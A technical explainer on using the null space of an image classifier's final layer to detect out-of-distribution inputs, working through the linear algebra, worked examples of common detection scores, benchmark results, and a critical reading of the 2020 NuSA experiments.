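# The null space of a classifier's final layer as a source of evidence about out-of-distribution inputs

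## Features, logits and the null space of the final layer

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detection methods, counts an image as OOD when its true label lies outside the training classes. Its example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 because it belongs to none of the ten classes. A blurred photograph of a dog remains in-distribution (ID) for a classifier with a dog class, since blurring does not change the label. Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "OOD detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified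 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". Its last step gives each training class a probability, with the probabilities summing to one, and it predicts the class with the highest. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that distinguishes species of cat and would label a photograph of a dog as one of them. The predicted class does not reliably get a low probability in such cases. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

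### From an image to class probabilities

An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers transform the grid until only a list of d numbers remains, the feature vector z. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, d is 2,048. The final layer then applies a matrix W, which has one row of d weights for each of the C classes, and adds a list of C constants, the bias b:

logits = Wz + b

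Each logit is therefore the dot product of z with the row for one class, plus a constant. The softmax function turns the C logits into probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

The exponential in the softmax accounts for some of the misplaced confidence. With ten classes, if one logit is 5 and the other nine are 0, the leading class has a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially, and that the output for an OOD input is rarely uniform.

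The final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits. Because the layer is linear and has fewer outputs than inputs, many different feature vectors produce the same logits. Two feature vectors do so exactly when their difference lies in the null space of the layer's weight matrix.

### The two components of a feature vector

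The row space of W contains every vector that one can build by scaling the rows of W and adding them. (Several papers call it the column space, because they write W transposed.) The null space contains every vector v for which Wv = 0. Since each entry of Wv is the dot product of v with one row, Wv = 0 means that v is perpendicular to all the rows, and so to the whole row space. Every feature vector splits in exactly one way into a part from each space:

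z = z_row + z_null

Multiplying z by W removes z_null, so Wz = Wz_row. Adding a null-space vector of any length to z therefore changes none of the logits. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2024) notes that an ID image and an OOD image have identical logits if their feature vectors differ only by a null-space vector.

Computing the split takes one more matrix. If the rows of W are linearly independent, that is, if W has full row rank, the projector

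P = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

extracts the row-space component. Reading from the right, W takes the dot products of z with the rows, (WWᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for the lengths of the rows and the overlaps between them, and Wᵀ assembles a vector from the rows with the corrected coefficients. The result Pz lies in the row space by construction. It also has the same logits as z, because WPz = WWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wz = Wz. The remainder z − Pz must then be the null-space component. Cook and colleagues avoid the matrix inverse in practice and obtain an orthonormal basis from a QR decomposition. If some rows depend on others the inverse does not exist, and a singular value decomposition can supply the basis.

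Because the components are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of z. The null-space fraction is the share that belongs to the null space:

null-space fraction = ‖z_null‖² / ‖z‖²

The NuSA score of Cook and colleagues, ‖z_row‖ / ‖z‖, equals the square root of one minus the fraction, so it contains the same information but falls as the fraction rises.

The fraction of a feature vector's squared norm that lies in the null space can change greatly without affecting the prediction. For example, let W have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), with no bias, and let z = (2, 1, 2). The logits are 2 and 3, and the probabilities are 27% and 73%. The null-space component is (0, 0, 2), so the fraction is 4/9. If the third feature rises from 2 to 200, the fraction rises above 0.999, but the logits and probabilities do not change.

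*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes the bias b by moving the origin of the feature space to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. If W has full row rank, W(z − o) then equals the logits. Because o lies in the row space, this shift leaves z_null unchanged but alters z_row and the fraction. Two experiments on the same network can therefore yield different fractions if only one moves the origin.

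### How architecture sets the size of the null space

The rank of W is the number of linearly independent rows. According to the rank-nullity theorem, the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to d, the number of columns. The rank cannot exceed C, so a network with more features than classes has at least d − C independent null directions, however it was trained.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) illustrates the point with ResNet-50, and Isaac-Medina and colleagues use a WideResNet-40 with 128 features. The table gives the counts for these networks and two others, assuming W has the highest rank its shape allows. A lower rank would make the null space larger. The last two columns describe a vector pointing in a random direction.

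| Network and training data | Features | Classes | Null directions | Mean null-space fraction of a random vector | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet-100 | 512 | 100 | 412 | 0.80 | 0.025 |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 10 | 118 | 0.92 | 0.033 |
| WideResNet-40, CIFAR-100 | 128 | 100 | 28 | 0.22 | 0.051 |
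| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Isaac-Medina and colleagues print 18 for the CIFAR-100 network, apparently a slip, since 128 − 100 is 28.)

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, has 768 features, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Barring an exact coincidence among the weights, the 1,000 rows of the final layer's weight matrix span all 768 dimensions, so the null space contains only the zero vector and different feature vectors always have different logits. Every image then has a null-space component of zero, so no experiment on this network can test whether OOD images have larger ones. The same transformer with a ten-class output layer, however, would have a null space of at least 758 dimensions.

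### Why a large fraction means little by itself

Suppose that a vector points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. One can choose perpendicular axes so that the first d − rank W of them span the null space. By symmetry each axis carries, on average, 1/d of the squared length. The expected null-space fraction is therefore

(d − rank W) / d

which is 0.51 for ResNet-50 and 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 network. Individual random vectors stay close to these averages. An appendix to *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, a dissertation, gives the variance of the squared length that falls on k of d axes as k(d − k) / (d²(d/2 + 1)), and the standard deviations in the table follow from it. The same distribution applies to a fixed vector and a random subspace, as a lemma in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every $p$-energy* (2026) establishes. So if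 the rows of W were random Gaussian vectors, with no training at all, any image would be likely to have a fraction near the baseline.

A fraction of 0.6 is thus almost ten standard deviations below the random baseline in the CIFAR-10 network but more than seven above it in the CIFAR-100 network, so raw fractions from different architectures are not comparable.

The baseline is also a poor standard for judging whether an input is familiar, because real feature vectors do not point in random directions. Those of ResNet-50, for instance, have no negative entries, because they are averages of ReLU outputs. Training also adjusts W and the features to each other. ID images may therefore have fractions far from the baseline, and OOD images may have similar ones. To tell whether a fraction is unusual, one has to compare it with the fractions of ID inputs in the same network.

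### Measuring detection

A detector gives each input a single number, its score, and flags the input as OOD if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The most common measure of a score's quality is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require a choice of threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input gets a more ID-like score than a randomly chosen OOD input. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the score tends to rank OOD inputs as more ID-like than ID inputs, and reversing its sign would turn 30% into 70%.

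AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can separate OOD inputs from ID inputs even when both score high. In the experiment with random noise and handwritten digits, the noise had an average top probability of 91%, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for the top probability as a score, because real digits usually had even higher probabilities. Likewise, an input's null-space fraction is informative only when compared with the level for ID inputs.

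FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. This definition treats ID inputs as the positive class, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. Their labeling makes no difference to AUROC, but taken literally, it changes FPR95 to the share of ID inputs that a detector rejects at the threshold where it rejects 95% of OOD inputs.

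Results also depend heavily on the choice of OOD images. Researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which are very different from them. Zöngür and colleagues report that, for ResNet-50, the top softmax probability has an AUROC of 76% and an FPR95 of 66% on near-OOD images, compared with 85% and 51% on far-OOD images.

The boundary between near and far test sets is partly a matter of convention. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sort them by content, counting other photographs of objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they sort its test sets by how well existing detectors perform on them. SSB-hard and NINCO, which are harder, count as near, while iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species), Textures and OpenImage-O count as far. This is somewhat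 circular, since a detector that uses different information might perform poorly on different sets. A survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), places iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group instead.

Some out-of-distribution test sets also contain in-distribution images. Wang and colleagues found that the "bubbly" category of Textures overlaps with ImageNet's bubble class, and that a large portion of the images in two popular scene collections, SUN and Places, are indistinguishable from in-distribution images. A detector is right to accept such an image, but the test counts this as an error.

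### Three claims about the null space

The case for using the null space in OOD detection involves three claims, which need different kinds of support.

Because Wz_null = 0, a score computed only from the class outputs does not change when z_null changes and z_row stays fixed. A real OOD image usually changes both, so a score based on logits may still detect an image with an unusual null-space component, because the change in z_row affects the logits.

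The information claim is that z_null differs between ID and OOD inputs in a way a detector can use. The algebra doesn't imply this, because the null space might hold only variation that ID and OOD inputs share, in which case a detector would lose nothing by ignoring it.

The length claim, that OOD inputs have larger null-space fractions than ID inputs, is more specific and can fail while the information claim holds. If a detector treats a high fraction as the sign of an OOD input, an AUROC of 80% would support both claims. An AUROC of 20% would support the information claim but count against the length claim, because the OOD inputs would mostly have the smaller fractions. At 50%, the information claim would remain open, since null-space components of equal relative length can still point in different directions. If a detector combines z_null with the logits, its overall AUROC supports the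 information claim only if removing the null-space part lowers the AUROC.

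## Which detection scores cannot register a null-space component

The claim about the algebra takes one line to prove. If v lies in the null space of W, then Wv = 0 and

W(z + v) = Wz + Wv = Wz

If v is in the null space of the final layer's weight matrix W, then W(z + v) = Wz for any feature vector z. The bias adds the same constants to both sides, so z and z + v have the same logits. A score that depends on z only through the logits therefore has the same value for both feature vectors.

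Suppose a classifier has three features, two classes and no bias, and the rows of W are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Each logit is the difference between two neighbouring features. Raising all three features by the same amount changes neither logit, so the null space is the line through (1, 1, 1). If an ID image has the feature vector (3, 1, 0) and an OOD image has (6, 4, 3), both give the logits (2, 1), because the vectors differ by (3, 3, 3). Their null-space fractions are 0.53 and 0.92. The NuSA score, where a low value indicates an unfamiliar input, is 0.683 for the ID image and 0.277 for the OOD image.

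### Scores computed from the logits

The maximum softmax probability is 0.731 for both images, and the maximum logit is 2 for both. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* as a replacement for the softmax probability, is also the same:

log Σᵢ exp(lᵢ) = log(e² + e¹) = 2.313

Once W has produced the logits, these scores differ in what they discard. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, here 2 − 2.313 = −0.313. Adding the same constant to every logit raises both terms equally, so the softmax probability stays the same while the energy score rises. Liu and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 photograph and an OOD image of a house number, with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. On a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, switching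 from the softmax probability to the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 51% to 33%. That gain comes from information still in the logits, not from anything W removed.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that a low score indicates an improbable input. But in the example, every point on the line through (3, 1, 0) and (6, 4, 3) has an energy score of 2.313, however rare such features are among training images. The logits define the density in their argument, and it need not match the density of the data along a null direction.

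Processing the logits further does not reveal a null-space component. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts from each logit its average over ID data before computing the energy, to remove the advantage some classes have on all inputs. If the features of two images differ only by a null-space component, their logits are identical, and the subtraction changes them by the same amounts, so the two images still receive the same score.

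The proof is about feature vectors and does not easily carry over to images. Cook and colleagues argue that if an input's features at some layer lie in that layer's null space, adding that input to a legitimate one leaves the output unchanged. This holds at the first layer, which receives the pixels directly. At later layers it requires the features of a sum of two images to equal the sum of their features, and the nonlinear functions between layers generally break that equality. The rest of the network determines whether any image has the features z + v.

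### A gradient score that rises with feature length

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which uses the class probabilities p but is not a function of the logits alone. GradNorm measures how strongly the Kullback–Leibler divergence between u and p would respond to small changes in W, where u is the uniform distribution that gives each of the C classes probability 1/C. This divergence is zero when p is uniform and grows as p moves away from uniform.

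The derivative with respect to the logit of class i is pᵢ − 1/C. That logit is the dot product of z with row i, plus a constant, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to row i is (pᵢ − 1/C)z. Stacking the rows gives the matrix (p − u)zᵀ. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of its entries, and the sum factorises:

GradNorm = ‖p − u‖₁ · ‖z‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. In the example the factor for the probabilities is 0.462 for both images, while the factor for the features is 4 for the ID image and 13 for the OOD image. The scores are about 1.85 and 6.01. Huang and colleagues treat larger values as more ID-like, so GradNorm ranks the OOD image as the more familiar one. It does register the null-space component, but in the opposite direction from the NuSA score.

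The direction (1, 1, 1) is an extreme case. When no feature is negative, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the features, and adding v changes it by the sum of the entries of v. As long as every feature stays non-negative, a null-space vector whose entries sum to zero would leave GradNorm unchanged, and one with a negative sum would lower it. If GradNorm used the gradient's Euclidean length instead, the score would rise whenever the null-space component got longer and the row-space component stayed fixed, because the two are perpendicular. Huang and colleagues tried several norms and found that the sum of absolute values detected OOD images best.

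In GradNorm's ablation on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet, ‖z‖₁ alone had an average AUROC of 75% over four OOD test sets, with larger values counted as ID. The probability factor alone had 82%, and the product of the two had 86%. OOD images thus tended to have smaller features overall in this network, which is why GradNorm worked. The experiment does not divide the features into row-space and null-space parts, so it does not show whether the OOD images had larger null-space fractions.

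ODIN, an older extension of the softmax score, is also a partial exception to the proof. It uses a gradient to alter the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, then scores the altered image. The final score is an ordinary softmax probability, but it is computed from the altered image's feature vector, so two images that start with equal logits can end up with different scores.

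### Clipping, pruning and scaling the features

Activation shaping methods modify z before the final layer and then compute an ordinary score, usually the energy score, from the new logits. The proof does not cover these methods, because the modified versions of z and z + v may differ by a vector outside the null space.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed that OOD images tend to produce a few very large features, so *ReAct* clips every feature at an upper limit c, replacing each zⱼ with min(zⱼ, c). With c = 4, the ID vector (3, 1, 0) is unchanged, while (6, 4, 3) becomes (4, 4, 3). The clip removes (2, 0, 0), which is not in the null space, so the OOD logits change from (2, 1) to (0, 1) and the energy score falls to 1.313. The predicted class also changes, but the top probability is still 0.731, so the softmax score still does not separate the images. With c = 5 it would, because the OOD logits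 would be (1, 1) and the top probability 0.5. Adding a shorter null-space vector, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), would push no feature over either limit, and all the scores would tie again.

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which sets the smallest features of each input to zero, often 90% of them. The ASH-P variant does only this. ASH-S also multiplies the surviving features by exp(Q/Qₚ), where Q is the sum of all features before pruning and Qₚ is the sum of the survivors. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SCALE, which multiplies the whole feature vector by this factor without pruning it. Every logit therefore grows in proportion if the final layer has no bias. A null-space component can affect SCALE's logits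 only by changing the size of the factor.

The table applies each operation to the example, with pruning set to remove the smallest of the three features.

| Operation | ID logits | OOD logits | ID energy score | OOD energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Clip at 5 (ReAct) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2.31 | 1.69 |
| Clip at 4 (ReAct) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.31 | 1.31 |
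| Prune (ASH-P) | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | 2.31 | 4.13 |
| Prune and scale survivors (ASH-S) | (5.44, 2.72) | (7.34, 14.68) | 5.50 | 14.68 |
| Scale everything (SCALE) | (5.44, 2.72) | (7.34, 3.67) | 5.50 | 7.36 |

Clipping makes the OOD image look less familiar than the ID image, but pruning and scaling make it look more familiar. The direction of the leak depends on which features the null-space vector raises and on the shaping rule. Zöngür and colleagues regard the leak as a defect because features that produce the same output can be pruned differently. Removing the null-space component before shaping would give both images the vector (5/3, −1/3, −4/3), so every shaped score would be the same for both.

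Some shaping rules also miss the null-space component altogether. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) describes a method that replaces an input's largest feature with the average largest value over ID images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. The result depends only on the order of the features, so (3, 1, 0) and (6, 4, 3) become identical. But a null-space vector that changed the order would usually change the result.

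Activation shaping can help a great deal on real images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report that clipping activations at the 90th percentile of ID features raised the energy score's average AUROC over four OOD test sets from 86% to 93%, but clipping at the 65th percentile gave only 74%. Djurisic and colleagues reached 95% on the same test sets with ASH-S.

Clipping a large feature changes both components of z, and either change could be responsible for these gains, so they are not evidence about the null space. Guglielmo and Masana found that clipping raised the AUROC of the energy score from 72% to 79% even for ViT-B/16, which has no null space when trained on ImageNet. ASH-S lowered it to 23%, so the score usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. They attribute such failures to features that can be negative. Q can then be close to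 zero or below it, and exp(Q/Qₚ) no longer has the meaning that ASH-S and SCALE give it.

Researchers also disagree about networks whose features are never negative. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of SCALE to the ratio Q/Qₚ being larger for ID images, and their proof that it is larger assumes that ID features have a higher mean relative to their spread. Guglielmo and Masana found that this assumption failed on three of four standard benchmarks. SCALE raised the AUROC of the energy score from 84% to 90% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but lowered it from 90% to 85% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The OOD image's larger ratio in the worked example is therefore not an artifact of small numbers.

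### Changing the weights instead

*WeiPer* (Granz, Heurich and Landgraf, 2024) adds random vectors to copies of the rows of W, without changing the features, and averages the maximum softmax probability over the copies. When W has a null space, a random vector almost always lies partly outside the row space, so the perturbed logits depend on the null-space component. For example, if the row (1, −1, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0.1), the corresponding logit stays at 2 for the ID image but rises to 2.3 for the OOD image.

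They also projected features onto purely random directions and found that ID and OOD inputs often had similar distributions there. From this and an analysis of the directions of greatest variance, they infer that the useful structure lies near the rows of W. This counts somewhat against the information claim, but a single projection is a weak test. The length of z_null combines every null direction, more than a thousand of them in ResNet-50, so differences too small to notice in any one direction could add up.

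### Distances between feature vectors

Other detectors measure the distance between z and the features of training images, which does not require the final layer. A null-space component affects this distance, but so does the rest of z.

The nearest-neighbour detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) divides each feature vector by its length and measures the distance to the k-th closest training vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Suppose that the ID vector (3, 1, 0) comes from a training image and that k = 1. After the division, the OOD vector lies 0.467 away from it. The two vectors originally differed only in the null space, but about three quarters of the squared distance now lies in the row space, because the OOD vector is longer and the division shrinks its row-space part more. That part now has length 0.277, compared with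 0.683 for the ID vector. These lengths are the NuSA scores. A nearest-neighbour distance therefore responds to the null-space fraction, but one cannot calculate the fraction from it.

The Mahalanobis distance weights directions by how much the training features vary along them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) the score is

max over classes c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

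where μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ a covariance matrix common to all classes. Written in terms of the principal directions of Σ, the squared distance is a sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ, where yᵢ is the displacement along direction i and λᵢ the variance there. Let (3, 1, 0) be a class mean and (1, 1, 1) a principal direction. The displacement (3, 3, 3) has a squared length of 27. If the variance along that direction is 9, the squared distance is 3, but if the variance is 0.25, it is 108. The same null-space component can be unremarkable or glaring, depending on how much ID images vary there.

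Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, examined which directions make the distance effective at detecting OOD inputs. They took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, and split its 512 principal directions into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. The AUROC was 94.05% with only the remaining 503, 93.92% with all 512, and 88.09% with only the top nine. The top nine were more useful for classification: in a related analysis that ignored the class means, a classifier using only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate.

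Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting the information claim, because directions of little use to the classifier were enough for detection. The support is indirect because the split comes from the variance of the data, not from W. The 503 directions are not the null space, and they evidently retain some information about the classes, since their accuracy of 20.5% in a ten-class task is about twice chance.

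Scores that use the whole feature vector do not always detect out-of-distribution inputs better than scores that use only the logits. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared both kinds on the same networks. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the energy score, which uses only the logits, had an average AUROC of 82%, against 73% for nearest neighbours and 64% for the Mahalanobis distance. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours had 81%, against 77% for the energy score. Yang and colleagues attribute such reversals to distances that mix the classifier's confidence with other properties of the features.

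### When both components change

Real OOD images usually also differ from ID images in the row-space component, so the energy score can detect many of them. Granz and colleagues note that OOD inputs often have lower logits.

The two components can also change together. Suppose an OOD image has features of about (2.55, 1.55, 1.05). This vector is as long as (3, 1, 0), but its row-space part is half as long and its null-space part is correspondingly longer. The NuSA score falls from 0.683 to 0.342. The logits fall from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5), and the energy score falls from 2.31 to 1.47. Both scores rank the image as less familiar than the ID image. If all OOD images differed from ID images only in this way, measuring the null-space component would add nothing to the energy score.

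## Null space analysis, tested on CIFAR-10 in 2020 and ImageNet in 2022

Only experiments can show whether the null-space component of real images provides information that the logits don't. Cook and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in 2020. Their method, null space analysis (NuSA), combines the score ‖z_row‖ / ‖z‖ with an extra term in the training loss. In 2022, Wang and colleagues applied the score, without the extra term, to a much larger network trained on ImageNet.

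### Large changes that leave the output the same

Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes too small for a person to notice that still alter a network's prediction. Cook and colleagues studied the reverse, changes so large that a person would dismiss the image as corrupted but that leave the output the same. One of them, Paul Gader, had come across this problem in the 1990s while working on handwritten word recognition. They also cite *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (2014), in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed that networks can classify unrecognisable images with high confidence. *On the Origin of Deep Learning* (2017), a history of the field, lists school bus, guitar and peacock among the labels that a network gave to meaningless patterns. It also likens the null space of a matrix to a blind spot, three years before NuSA.

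The null space only partly explains the fooling images. Adding a null-space vector never raises a logit, so a pattern with a confident label must also have a component to which the network responds. The null space explains how an image can contain that component and still look like something else.

Cook and colleagues illustrate this with an original image, some noise from a null space, and the sum of the two, which looks heavily corrupted but gives the same output as the original. They do not specify the network or the layer. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) describes a similar construction in full. The first layer of its network reduces the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 32 numbers, which leaves a null space of 752 dimensions. Li and Short took the null-space part of one image and the remaining part of another,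 scaled both down to keep the pixels within range, and added them. In one example, a person sees a 7, but the network classifies the image as a 2 with 99.9% confidence.

They repeated this with pictures of clothing, hiding a shirt in an image of trousers. The network labelled the result a shirt with 86.4% confidence. It was equally confident when given only the shirt picture at the same reduced contrast, as the algebra requires.

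Whether such images exist depends on the first layer. Li and Short expect a convolutional network to have few or none, because the added pattern would have to lie in the null space of every filter in the layer. A vision transformer first applies one matrix to each square patch of the image. In a ViT-base with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, this matrix reduces 3,072 colour values to 768 numbers, so 2,304 directions have no effect. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the input also has 768 values. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found only two null directions in that case.

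These constructions use the null space of the first layer rather than the final layer. The first layer removes the added pattern, so every later layer receives the same input as it would without the pattern. The final feature vector z is therefore unchanged, and so is a NuSA score computed from z. Detecting the pattern requires computing the score at the first layer.

Wang and colleagues describe the demonstration by Cook and colleagues differently, as an intense change to an image that alters its features only within the null space of the final layer. Such a change would affect the final-layer score, but the nonlinear layers between the image and the final layer make it hard to construct.

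### Computing the score

The score applies to any fully connected layer that has fewer outputs than inputs. For the final layer, the QR decomposition that Cook and colleagues use can factorise the transpose of W as

Wᵀ = QR

where Q has C columns, all perpendicular to each other and of length 1, and R is upper triangular. The columns of Q span the same space as the rows of W, so the projector P equals QQᵀ. Multiplying by Q does not change the length of a vector, so ‖QQᵀz‖ = ‖Qᵀz‖ and

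NuSA = ‖Qᵀz‖ / ‖z‖

In the earlier example, W has the rows (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1). Dividing the first row by its length gives (1, −1, 0)/√2. Subtracting from the second row its projection onto that vector leaves (0.5, 0.5, −1), and dividing this by its length gives (1, 1, −2)/√6. For the ID image with features z = (3, 1, 0), the dot products with these two vectors are 1.414 and 1.633. Their squares add up to 4.667. Dividing that by 10, the squared length of z, and taking the square root gives a score of √0.4667 = 0.683, as before.

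W is fixed after training, so it needs to be decomposed only once for all test images. Each image then requires C additional dot products, about as much computation as calculating the logits.

During training, Cook and colleagues add the score to the loss, summed over the fully connected layers:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ_l ‖P(W_l)x_l‖ / ‖x_l‖

Here x_l is the input to layer l, W_l is that layer's weight matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At test time, they compute the score alongside the prediction. The system outputs the predicted class if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise labels the input an outlier. They do not specify whether the test score comes from one layer or from the sum over layers.

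### The penalty and the threshold point in opposite directions

Training minimises the total loss, so the penalty as printed favours low scores on the training images, which means large null-space fractions. But the test rule classifies images with low scores as outliers. Taken literally, the method therefore trains the network to make familiar images look like outliers.

The text of the 2020 paper supports both directions. Cook and colleagues say they maximise the projection of training data into the null space, which agrees with the printed penalty. A few lines later, they say the aim is to push everything into the null space except the training classes, which agrees with the test rule. In an appendix caption, they explain that they inverted the NuSA scores so that higher values mean "more likely an outlier", as with the other methods, which confirms that low scores indicate outliers. The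 histograms under that caption don't show which group of images had the lower scores, because the caption assigns blue to the known classes and the main text assigns it to the unknown ones.

Later work suggests a mistake in the printed penalty. In *Null Space Analysis for Detecting Unknown Objects During Automatic Target Recognition Tasks* (2023), Cook, Khoury and colleagues used NuSA on sonar data to flag objects that are neither expected targets nor known false alarms. They describe the method as minimising the information in the null space, the opposite of the 2020 wording, and report that it outperformed similar methods. Minimising that information would give familiar inputs high scores, so a low score would suggest an unfamiliar input.

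The abstract of Cook's (2025) dissertation, *Competency Awareness Using Null Space Projections*, describes NuSA as "computing and controlling" the size of null space projections relative to the size of the data, a description that fits either sign.

Most likely, Cook and colleagues meant to keep training images out of the null space, and the 2020 paper has the wrong sign in the formula and in one sentence. They could still have run the formula as printed. A penalty with the wrong sign would not necessarily ruin detection if it moves known and unknown images together and mostly preserves their order. Anyone reproducing the experiment would have to try both signs.

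### Five known classes and five unknown ones

Cook and colleagues had applied NuSA only to fully connected layers, which by themselves classify photographs poorly. They therefore began with a WideResNet, a convolutional network, trained on 47,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They removed its output layer and fed its features into a small new network. The new network had one hidden layer, with 64 inputs and 32 sigmoid outputs, and an output layer with one output for each known class. The hidden layer's matrix therefore has a null space of at least 32 dimensions, and the output layer's has at least 27 when there are five known classes.

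In each experiment, the small network trained on two to nine of the ten classes, and the rest served as outliers in the test. This range allows 1,012 different splits. The experiments used λ = 0.1.

The penalty had little or no effect on accuracy. The average accuracies with and without it were nearly identical, and their error bars of one standard deviation overlapped heavily. For each number of known classes, the averages cover the first twenty splits that a standard Python function lists, or all ten when nine classes are known. The function does not list the splits in random order. If the classes were in their usual sequence, all twenty splits with five known classes include airplanes, automobiles and birds.

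Stable accuracy does not show which sign Cook and colleagues used, because training can move the output layer's score in either direction without changing a logit. Lengthening the null-space part of the hidden outputs lowers the score, and shortening it raises the score. The hidden layer's inputs are fixed features from the WideResNet, so training can change the score there only by turning the rows of the weight matrix towards the data or away from it.

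For outlier detection they report averages over all 252 ways of choosing five known classes out of ten. They compared NuSA with ten algorithms from PyOD, a Python toolbox for outlier detection. NuSA did better than several of these, but three did better than NuSA:

- Angle-based outlier detection uses the angles between a point and pairs of other points. Seen from a point far outside the data, the other points all lie in similar directions.
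- Nearest-neighbour detection uses the distance to the closest training points.
- The local outlier factor compares how densely points are packed around an input with how densely they are packed around its neighbours.

Cook and colleagues show the results as curves, without AUROC values. They examined one split more closely, with airplanes, birds, dogs, horses and trucks as the known classes. The NuSA scores of known and unknown images overlapped. The two groups' average scores appeared to be further apart than with the three better methods, but those methods separated the groups better because their scores were less spread out within each group.

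They claim that NuSA's advantage is convenience, since a single network both classifies inputs and detects outliers. They acknowledge that it detects outliers less well than the best algorithms, and doubt that any one method would be enough in practice.

#### The feature extractor had already seen the unknown classes

The WideResNet was trained on all ten classes, including those that served as "unknown" in each test. Only the small network on top of it was trained on a restricted set of classes. This probably made the unknown images easier to detect than images from a truly new class would have been.

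To see why, suppose the extractor had ten features and each class activated only its own. A classifier for the first five classes could have rows along the first five axes, and its null space would be spanned by the other five. Photographs from known classes would have a null-space fraction of 0, and those from unknown classes a fraction of 1. The separation would be perfect, but only because the extractor had learned a feature for each "unknown" class. It would have no such feature for an apple, which belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and an apple's image might activate some of the first five features.

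The rival algorithms may have benefited too, if they used the same features, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the absolute performance. But NuSA may have benefited more, because it measures the directions that the small network does not use, and features of the omitted classes may well lie there.

Two missing comparisons also limit what the experiment can show about the null space. Cook and colleagues did not compare NuSA with scores from the small network's own logits, such as the maximum softmax probability, so the unknown images may have been just as easy to detect from the logits alone. They also report no NuSA detection results for the network trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the separation came from the penalty. If the test rule ran as printed, the results support the length claim (that unfamiliar inputs have larger null-space fractions) only for networks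 trained with this penalty on features that already encode the unfamiliar classes.

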